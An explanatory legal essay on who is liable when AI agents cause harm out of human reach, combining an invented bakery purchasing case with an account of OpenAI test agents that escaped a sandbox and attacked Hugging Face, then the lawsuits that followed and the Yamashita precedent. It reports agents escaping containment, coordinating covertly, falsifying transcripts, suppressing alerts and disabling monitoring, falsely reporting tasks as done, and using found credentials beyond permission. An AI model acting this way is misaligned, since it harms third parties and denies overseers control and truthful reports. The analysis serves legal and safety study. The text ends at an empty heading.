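# Who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm while out of reach of human instruction

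## When an AI agent is out of reach, and what liability is meant to achieve

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and accounts, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, buy supplies and move money. An agent is out of reach when no responsible human can instruct it or stop it in time to prevent a harm. Liability law settles who pays for that harm. Courts have long experience with delegates nobody could reach, such as troops in the field or a ship's captain at sea, but very little with software. The question of who pays became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

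Most cases will be more ordinary. Suppose a bakery chain has an AI agent that buys supplies overnight. The purchasing manager has told it to keep the shops in flour and has given it rules for price rises and shortages. At two in the morning, the supplier's website rejects an order because the bakery's account has expired, which the instructions do not cover. The agent searches the bakery's files and finds a password that a former employee brought from an earlier job at a café. It uses the café's account to place the order for delivery to the bakery. Everyone at the bakery is asleep, and anyone there would have refused to allow this. The supplier takes $9,000 from the café's bank account. The café, which has never dealt with the bakery, finds out when its rent payment bounces.

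The details are invented but plausible. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent chooses the inventory, sets prices and hires staff. The shopping agent in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) bought 72 eggs that were not on its user's list and could find no record of why. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a case similar to the stray password. A coding agent at PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental firms, hit a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's production database. Unlike PocketOS, which chose to use its agent and had contracts with its suppliers, the café had no say in the agent's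 use and has no contract with the bakery or the agent's maker. It must therefore rely on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which applies even between strangers.

### Four ways of being out of reach

Sometimes nobody can reach an AI agent. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submarine drone on a long dive cannot receive orders, and a drone in the air loses its link when an enemy jams it. The deployer (the person or organisation that sets the agent to work) usually knows this beforehand. A navy that sends a drone under the ice for three weeks has chosen to give up control for that time, so it must build any restraints it wants into the drone. Deployers have less choice about jamming, but they should expect it when they fly a drone near an enemy with jammers.

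The bakery had a working connection all night, but nobody was watching, which is a far more common problem than a lost connection. An agent can also finish before a person has read what it is doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest stretches, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, and Anthropic infers that they still supervise, but in a different way. That inference is fair for a programmer at a screen, but it does not carry over to a bakery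 at two in the morning. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a vendor's analysis of coding work, reports that more than 80% of long-running turns had little supervision.

The bakery can fix most of this by spending money. It can pay a night clerk, buy an alarm that wakes the purchasing manager, or make the agent hold anything unusual until eight o'clock. Holding is probably the best option, because a clerk who cannot follow what the agent is doing will not stop it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that monitoring will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

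An agent may also receive an instruction and not follow it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that ran around the clock with their own email accounts and control of their own virtual machines. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise, and some of these false reports claimed that the agent had deleted confidential information. An owner who receives such a report believes that the agent is following instructions. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study shows that such failures happen, but not how often. More supervisors would not have helped much. A way to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as cancelling its passwords, would help, as would better training by the developer,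 the company that trains or builds the system.

A deployer may also disappear or be hard to identify. A start-up might close while its agent keeps placing orders from a rented server until the prepaid month ends. Or the café's records might show only a login from a cloud provider's address. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, calls this invisibility, meaning that people harmed by an agent may not know that an agent was involved, let alone whose it was.

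What a liability rule can do depends on why the agent was out of reach. If the deployer chose to work without a communication channel, a court can judge that choice and the instructions the agent received. If nobody was watching, the court can compare the cost of monitoring with the size of the loss. Neither inquiry helps much when the agent disobeyed, because the deployer may have taken every sensible precaution and the fault, if there is one, may lie in the training. A rule that holds the deployer liable is useless if nobody can find the deployer. In that case, either someone else has to pay, or someone must have recorded the deployer's name or collected a deposit before the agent started.

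### Who controls what, and who sees what

The developer and the deployer are sometimes the same company, as when an AI company runs its own agent. The user is the person who gives the agent its daily instructions, often an employee of the deployer. In the bakery's case the positions look like this:

| Party | Controls | Can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the company that built the agent | Training, built-in limits, default behaviour, the uses it permits | Its own tests, and fragments of what customers do |
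| Deployer: the bakery | The task, passwords, spending limits, running hours, staff on call | The agent's records and its own accounts, if someone looks |
| User: the purchasing manager | Daily instructions and approvals | What the agent displays or reports |
| Victim: the café | Its own passwords and bank alerts | The damage, afterwards |

Nobody in the table knows everything relevant. The developer may know from testing how the agent reacts to a rejected order, but not that the bakery keeps an old password in a shared folder. The bakery could discover the password but has no idea how the agent will react. The developer also has a limited view of what its customers' agents do. Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably join the separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so it sees individual actions rather than the whole task.

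Interface proposes that responsibility should move from user to developer as agents become more autonomous and users lose control over how the agents work. This is sensible as a general direction, but it fits the bakery's case only partly, because the bakery remains responsible for the contents of the shared folder however autonomous the agent becomes.

### The choices that liability could influence

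Liability prevents harm only if it changes something a developer or deployer does before the agent gets out of reach. It could change six main things.

- Limits on scope and credentials. A purchasing agent with one supplier account, a spending ceiling and no access to old files could not have charged the café.
- Standing instructions for the cases that someone foresaw. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that anticipating every scenario would be impossibly costly, so every set of instructions has gaps.
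- Fallback behaviour, meaning what an agent does, by design, when it loses contact or meets a case outside its instructions. Stopping is a good fallback for a flour order and a poor one for a vehicle in the fast lane. It also requires the agent to notice that it has left familiar ground, and the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could not reliably do so.
- Check-ins, at which the agent pauses and asks a person. On the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, Anthropic found. At night a check-in protects the café only if the agent waits for the answer.
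- Logs of what the agent did and on whose instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, creates records that show what information each participant had when a transaction is in dispute. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that such a record is no help to a customer whose agent has bought something unapproved. A log's value lies in showing who was careless, and in the knowledge that it will.
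- The decision not to deploy, or not at night, or not for this task.

Many deployers already make some of these choices without a court prompting them. In a sample of 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through its models, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model classified the actions.

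### Why some person or company must answer

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it owns nothing and the café cannot sue it. Unless a human or company is held liable for the $9,000, the café bears the loss.

Legislators have begun to address attempts to avoid liability by blaming AI. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It removes only that defense, so defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be used to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

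Delaware is considering a draft bill that comes closer to an exception. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would let businesses test an "artificial intelligence company" managed by an AI agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that this would create a defined entity to hold responsible and claim damages from. Both have a stake in the plan, because Nay's company leads the partnership developing it and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The café could sue the company itself. The company's single owner would not be liable for its debts, except after underfunding it or using it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. Applicants would have to swear that they can terminate the agent, which is a useful requirement if the agent has stopped obeying.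 The draft leaves the amount of minimum capital to the Secretary of State.

That capital matters because it may be all the café can collect. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca warns that such entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread a business over many of them with little money in each. Many would also run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. The plan is some way from becoming law. In October the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee demanded documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn wrote that nobody had introduced the bill as of mid-November.

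### Negligence, strict liability and two tests

Liability has two purposes. Compensation gives the café its money back. Deterrence gives whoever expects to pay a reason to prevent the loss. Economists model deterrence by comparing the cost of precautions with the harm they prevent.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. California's version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in its analysis of the 2026 rule, makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The café would normally have to prove that the bakery was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. A court would ask whether a reasonable business could have foreseen this kind of harm, and would look at industry standards and published research to decide what care was due. Gabison and Xian add two forms that suit delegation.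 Negligent selection is choosing an unsuitable agent without proper checks, and negligent supervision is failing to monitor or control it. When an agent is out of reach, the carelessness nearly always comes before the harm. The bakery may well have been careless the previous spring, when someone gave the agent access to every shared folder, though it did nothing wrong at two in the morning.

If the bakery took reasonable care, it pays nothing under negligence, and the café bears the loss unless the developer was careless. The café may also lose a good claim for lack of proof, because the evidence is on other companies' computers.

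Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Courts usually reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities and some defective products. Under strict liability, the café would need to show that the bakery's agent took the money, but not that the bakery was careless. A bakery that must pay even if it was careful has a reason to consider whether running the agent overnight is worth it at all, a reason that negligence liability seldom provides.

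It is difficult to choose whom to hold strictly liable. Gabison and Xian set out the case for holding the developer liable: users may be unable to detect a defect or change how the agent works, and the law should put the loss on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. They also note the developer's reply that it cannot foresee how customers will use the agent and so cannot quantify the risk. Both arguments have force in the bakery's case, since the developer could have built an agent that stops when an account expires, and the bakery could have deleted the password at almost no cost.

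Two tests therefore apply to any legal model for an agent out of reach. The first is whether it holds someone responsible who can be found and can pay. The second is whether it leads that party to reduce the risk in advance by changing one of the six choices above. A model can pass one test and fail the other. A public fund could repay the café its $9,000, but the bakery would then have no reason to clear out its folders. A heavy fine on the bakery would probably get the folders cleared, but would leave the café without its rent. Making the purchasing manager personally liable might fail both tests, since the manager cannot retrain the agent and may not have $9,000.

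## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the lawsuits that followed

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls on their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents. It never lost its connection to them and could have ended the test at any moment, but nobody there knew of the attack until a week after it was over. OpenAI was in much the same position as the sleeping bakery, though it had far more warning.

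Responsibility for the attack depends largely on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. Two of the three main accounts of this were published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no fee, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to AI models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own handling of the incident, so it provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about the staff.

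California Attorney General Rob Bonta gave the third account on 16 November in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint consists of allegations that the state has to prove. Bonta has an interest in making OpenAI look reckless, just as OpenAI has an interest in looking careful.

### A hacking test with the safeguards off

OpenAI tests its models before release to learn what they can do and which safeguards they will need. One test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The model works as an agent inside a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the internet and the company's other systems. OpenAI turns off the filters that stop its commercial models from hacking, because the test can't measure the ability of a model that refuses to try. Two models took part in the July attack: GPT-5.6 Sol,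 a version of which OpenAI already sold, and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype did most of the damage.

Developers have good reason to turn off a filter that would distort a test's results, but that reason does not apply to every safeguard. OpenAI later concluded that the guardrails in its commercial products would have identified the attack as unsafe. An alarm that alerted an engineer without interfering with the model would probably have left the results intact. OpenAI now plans to monitor what its models write as they reason, so it evidently thinks such an alarm is workable.

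Some agents were also told to exploit security flaws that could not be exploited, which the test's designers had not intended. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually the ones with these broken tasks. OpenAI described the prototype as "highly persistent". An agent whose fallback behaviour was to stop and report an impossible task would have had no reason to leave the sandbox.

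### The warnings from May to early July

The trouble began on 8 May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on the internet but had no internet access. It tried to break out and failed. Over the next few days, other agents began leaving one another notes in a shared internal service, and the notes grew into a message board. The table combines OpenAI's report with the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August at Black Hat, a security conference.

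| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet | An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access | Began training the persistent prototype on 11 June, with access to the same shared service |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
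| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in | Took the service offline, revoked passwords and blocked the flaw |
| 7 July | | Leaders had not grasped what the message board meant | Resumed the tests |

By 27 June some OpenAI employees knew that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and had used an internal service to get further into the network. The employees who decided ten days later that testing could resume apparently did not know this, or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI writes that the significance of the messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", but accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and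 failed to act on them.

In OpenAI's favour, its staff investigated the alarms of late June and early July and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The agents later got out through a different, previously unknown flaw. But a two-day pause gave staff time to repair the service, not to find out why the agents had attacked it. The impossible tasks and the persistent prototype were still in the test on 7 July.

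### The attack, and how OpenAI learned of it

OpenAI started a new round of ExploitGym on 8 July, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used a new message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. The state says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

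According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they also accessed five customer datasets, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for the answers to a test, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to work out how the automatic scorer detected cheating. The agents had assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

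Under either explanation, the break-in was a by-product of work OpenAI had assigned, and nobody at the company wanted it. The company did not end the attack, which wound down on 12 July when many of the agents' runs stopped for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Responders found passwords for Hugging Face among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the passwords after discovering that its attacker had them. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

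Accounts of how OpenAI discovered its role differ in emphasis. OpenAI begins with its own alert and presents the link to Hugging Face as a result of its investigation. The California Attorney General omits the alert from his opening summary, where he alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, "days later". Willison, drawing on the Black Hat talk, also says OpenAI discovered its role during the conversation about passwords.

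The facts in these versions are mostly compatible. Six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, OpenAI did detect an intrusion by itself, but it was a separate one into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the two. A court judging OpenAI's care would probably find it more damaging that on 17 July, despite repeated evidence of agents escaping, the company still thought it might be a victim.

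Courts are supposed to be able to use logs to determine who was careless, but the transcripts of these events are weaker evidence because the agents could alter part of them. Agents worked on ways to falsify their own records, and Wijk and colleagues found some falsified steps in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though the falsifications they saw were small.

### The Medicare breach, which the victim did not know about

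In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay matters more for liability than the damage does. Hugging Face noticed its intruder and began changing its passwords before OpenAI got in touch. But for at least two months, the Australian government could not check its records, warn anyone or ask for compensation, because it did not know anything had happened. A developer that expects most victims never to find out will expect to pay few of them, however strict the liability rule is.

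There may be other victims in this position. Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have harmed nobody outside the company, but any outsider who was harmed would have to learn of it from OpenAI, which has little reason to tell them unless the law requires it.

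### A nonprofit sues in the victim's place

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, by accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission or causing others to do so. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code.

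LASST could not sue directly under that statute, which gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data. It sued instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use a breach of almost any other statute as the unlawful practice, so LASST alleges that the hacking was one.

This route has its own difficulty, which lawyers call standing. To bring a private claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a plaintiff must itself have lost money or property because of what the company did. LASST says it lost dozens of hours of staff time because employees put other projects aside to explain the attack to officials and the public in three briefings.

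The argument has a reasonable basis in precedent. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time countering the insurer's policy. That time had to serve an existing mission and be separate from work on the lawsuit. OpenAI can reply that a group like LASST explains AI incidents to regulators anyway, or that the briefings were groundwork for the suit. If a judge agrees with either reply, the case will end without a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law.

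Hugging Face would not have this problem. Bot Mutiny reports that Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told WIRED his group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action, which he attributed to "structural reasons". These might include its ties to OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer and investigated the attack with it. A lawsuit would also require Hugging Face to let OpenAI's lawyers examine its security. Hugging Face could recover the cost of its investigation and repairs, but that may be small compared with the value of good relations with one of the largest companies in its industry.

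The café in the bakery case has fewer reasons not to sue, but with $9,000 at stake it has little reason to hire a lawyer, so a deterrent that depends on the victim suing is weak in both cases.

LASST is asking for an injunction, a court order whose breach can lead to penalties for contempt of court. It is not asking for damages, so winning would not compensate Hugging Face. Whitmer told Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, that he hopes an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop their models. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the attack "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

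### Whose knowledge counts in hacking law

Legislators wrote hacking laws with human hackers in mind. California's statute covers someone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes another to access it. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. These words exempt people who enter the wrong system by mistake, but they are hard to apply when software does the hacking and no employee knows.

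LASST quotes METR's finding that some agents described their conduct in their written reasoning as "out of scope and unethical", and another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If an OpenAI employee had written those words and carried on, the question of knowledge would be close to settled. But an agent is not a legal person, so a court would need a rule for treating what an agent writes as something that OpenAI knew, and neither statute contains one.

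The alternative is to look at what the staff knew. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", Lotz reports. Actual knowledge is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline, in which nobody connected the agents to Hugging Face before 20 July. Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately choosing not to confirm it. LASST can point to the employees who saw forbidden internet access in May, and to the on-call staff who let the test run in June. It argues that OpenAI chose to disable the guardrails and to set tasks that the agents could not solve as intended.

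This is probably enough to show carelessness, but wilful blindness requires more. OpenAI's responders investigated the alarms and shut down the compromised service, which people don't do when they are trying not to find out. Their mistake was to stop investigating too soon. Knowing that agents might reach the internet also doesn't amount to knowing that they were inside Hugging Face's servers. A court could read "causes to be accessed" broadly enough to cover an employee who knowingly set dangerous agents to work without knowing where they would go. But that reading would stretch the statute, and the same wording also applies in criminal cases, where people can be sent to prison.

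A rule that makes responsibility depend on knowledge also gives developers a reason not to monitor their agents. Suppose two companies run the same test. One has engineers read the agents' reasoning every hour, and the other stores it unread. If the agents attack a third party, the first company has a record of what its engineers knew, while the second can honestly say that none of its staff knew. The doctrine of wilful blindness applies to a company that avoids the logs because it suspects trouble, but not to one that never paid anyone to read them.

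The remedy LASST seeks has the same problem. LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. If agents escaped again and nobody noticed for a week, OpenAI could argue that it had obeyed the order because it didn't know about the access. The suit also asks for a ban on unfair business practices, which is broader but so vague that OpenAI would struggle to know what it had to change. An order requiring staff to halt any test in which an agent reaches the internet would be easier to follow and to enforce.

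### What Civil Code section 1714.46 takes away, and what it leaves

LASST relies on California Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking and the company did not. The legislature passed the section in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. OpenAI is covered because it both developed and used the agents.

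The section removes one defense but creates no right to sue, so the plaintiff must still find a claim elsewhere in the law and prove all of it. If the café sued the bakery for negligence, the bakery could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it would still win if it had taken reasonable care.

Defendants also keep their other arguments. Three of them would matter if Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence:

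- Causation. OpenAI could argue that something other than its agents did the damage, but its own report makes this nearly hopeless.
- Foreseeability. OpenAI describes the attack as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and the flaw that let the agents out was indeed new. But negligence law generally asks whether the defendant could have foreseen this kind of harm, and need not require that it foresaw the exact route. Agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over an internal service in June. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and on this point it has the better of the argument.
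- Comparative fault, which reduces damages by the share of blame that belongs to others. Users of Hugging Face had left passwords exposed on the public internet, and Hugging Face's servers had flaws that the agents exploited. If Hugging Face proved a loss of $1 million and a jury put 20% of the blame on it, Hugging Face would collect $800,000.

The section helps LASST less with the hacking claim. LASST has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", so OpenAI can contest that point without raising a defence. It can say that no employee knew of the access, which is similar to saying that the AI acted alone, but not the same. A judge might decide that the legislature meant to exclude both arguments. On a plain reading, though, the section stops OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defence but doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI knew of the access.

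The wording raises another doubt because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The agents harmed Hugging Face directly, whereas LASST's harm is the time its staff chose to spend on briefings, and OpenAI may argue that the agents did not cause that. The section works best for a direct victim with an ordinary negligence claim, but Hugging Face has not sued so far.

### The suit against five developers, and the Attorney General's

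A wider suit followed on 12 November, when four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Whitmer is one of the nonprofits' lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, along with incidents involving Anthropic's models, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Such an order would limit the activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity companies undertake, whereas LASST's suit is mainly about how carefully they do it.

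Bonta filed the state's suit four days later. He has two advantages over LASST. The Attorney General may sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public without showing any loss of his own, so diverted staff time is not an issue in his case. His complaint also applies the word "knowingly" to a different act, developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It therefore matters much less whether any OpenAI employees knew about Hugging Face, and they certainly knew that they had switched off the safeguards.

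As part of the case, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI promised secure sandboxes and constant oversight while breaking its own internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. A practice can be fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. To prove this, the state has to compare OpenAI's assurances with its conduct, which doesn't require deciding whether an agent's reasoning counts as a company's knowledge.

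The other claim is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Standard examples are a blocked road and a polluted river, and the usual remedy is an order to abate (remove) the cause. The claim suits a continuing danger better than a single accident. OpenAI can argue that the attack hit one private company and that the danger has passed, because it withdrew ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training of the prototype five days later.

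The state replies by pointing to a larger pattern of more than 80 losses of control, and argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be next. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also relied on OpenAI's later disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This evidence is useful to the state because it concerns agents that OpenAI had put to work, not the test it has since withdrawn.

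Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions. The complaint about being singled out has some merit as a matter of fairness, though the suit of 12 November partly addresses it. It is a weak defence to negligence or nuisance, because a court can find that a whole industry has been careless.

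Bonta's suit asks for a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of the 700 attacking agents, the penalty would be $3.5 million. Either sum would be too small to change the plans of a company of OpenAI's size.

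The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and to surrender its profits from the alleged violations. It would be hard to trace any profit to a prototype OpenAI never sold, so the court orders are the part of the suit most likely to make testing safer, provided they specify what OpenAI must do when an agent leaves its sandbox.

Even a state government has had trouble getting the facts from OpenAI. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company on 30 September, and he alleges that it answered his office's demands with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so. A café with a $9,000 claim would have much less power to find out what an agent did and who had seen the warnings.

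Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is the more serious fault, because it means someone at the company recognised the sign and did not act on it. The on-call staff of 27 June came close to doing that. The leaders who restarted the tests on 7 July seem to have missed what their colleagues had found, so the case against them is that they should have known. Courts have developed that standard most fully for military commanders.

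## Yamashita and Bemba: commanders who could not reach their troops

Command responsibility is the criminal liability of a superior who failed to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. For eighty years, courts have applied it to people who were far from the crimes and said they had not known about them or could have done nothing. The two best-known cases had opposite results. In 1946 the United States hanged the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose communications with his troops had largely broken down. In 2018 the International Criminal Court (ICC) acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese rebel leader who had stayed at home while his troops fought abroad but could still give them orders.

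### Yamashita: convicted without a finding that he knew

Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, eleven days before American forces landed. By the time he surrendered the following September, Japanese troops had murdered, raped and tortured civilians and prisoners of war across the islands. American military prosecutors listed 123 sets of crimes. In one, they alleged that troops had brutally mistreated and killed more than 25,000 unarmed civilians in Batangas province. Others concerned Manila, where Japanese forces massacred residents during the battle for the city in February 1945.

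The prosecutors charged Yamashita with disregarding his duty to control his troops and thereby permitting them to commit atrocities, but not with ordering the atrocities.

Yamashita replied that he had known nothing of the crimes and that they went against his orders. He had taken over a disorganised army that was short of food and fuel. American attacks had wrecked his communications, and he had moved his headquarters to the mountains of northern Luzon. Many of the troops in Manila belonged to the navy, came under his tactical command only late in the campaign, and stayed in the city after he had ordered a withdrawal.

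A military commission of five American generals acknowledged that Yamashita had faced serious difficulties, including poor communications, but convicted him on 7 December 1945 and sentenced him to death. Their main reasoning appears in a later judgment of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The generals thought it absurd to treat a commander as a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, but held that he may be criminally liable when such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt "to discover and control" them.

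Yamashita asked the US Supreme Court to order his release. In *In re Yamashita* (1946), six justices refused, two dissented and one took no part. Chief Justice Stone, writing for the majority, found that the law of war requires a commander to control his troops by taking "such appropriate measures as are within his power". He based this duty on treaties such as the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires lawful forces to have a commander who is responsible for his subordinates. He reasoned that the law protects civilians and prisoners mainly through commanders, so it would largely fail if a commander could neglect their protection without punishment.

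Those last words should have helped a general whose communications had broken down. But Stone held that the Court could decide only whether the commission had authority to try Yamashita and whether the charge described a real offence. The generals on the commission were to judge what he had been able to do. The Court therefore limited a commander's duty to what was within his power, but never checked whether Yamashita had done what he could.

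Justice Murphy thought the charge was unjust. He wrote that the United States had done everything possible to destroy Yamashita's control of his army and then condemned him for not having it. He also wrote, "Not even knowledge of these crimes was attributed to him," and warned that the precedent could one day reach American generals and presidents. His argument is strongest for crimes committed after Yamashita's communications were cut, and weaker for the first weeks of the command, when Yamashita could presumably still issue orders and demand reports. The commission, however, did not sort the crimes by date or by what he could have done about each.

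Justice Rutledge objected mainly to the trial. The commission had admitted hearsay and written statements from witnesses whom the defence could not question, and had refused the defence more time after prosecutors added 59 items to the charges just before the trial opened. He also pointed out that neither the charge nor the verdict made clear whether Yamashita knew of the crimes and let them continue or merely failed to find out, an ambiguity that has troubled lawyers ever since. The army hanged Yamashita less than three weeks after the decision.

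Later lawyers have tried to supply the missing finding. The United Nations War Crimes Commission, which published reports of the post-war trials, treated the scale of the crimes as evidence that Yamashita either knew of them or had failed in a duty to find out. It conceded that the law needed further clarification. The ICTY judges interpreted the verdict as based on notice, since atrocities on that scale over eleven months should have prompted him to investigate. This is the most defensible reading of the verdict, but it doesn't answer Yamashita's main point, because widespread crimes put a commander on notice only if some news of them reaches him.

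### What Article 28 requires

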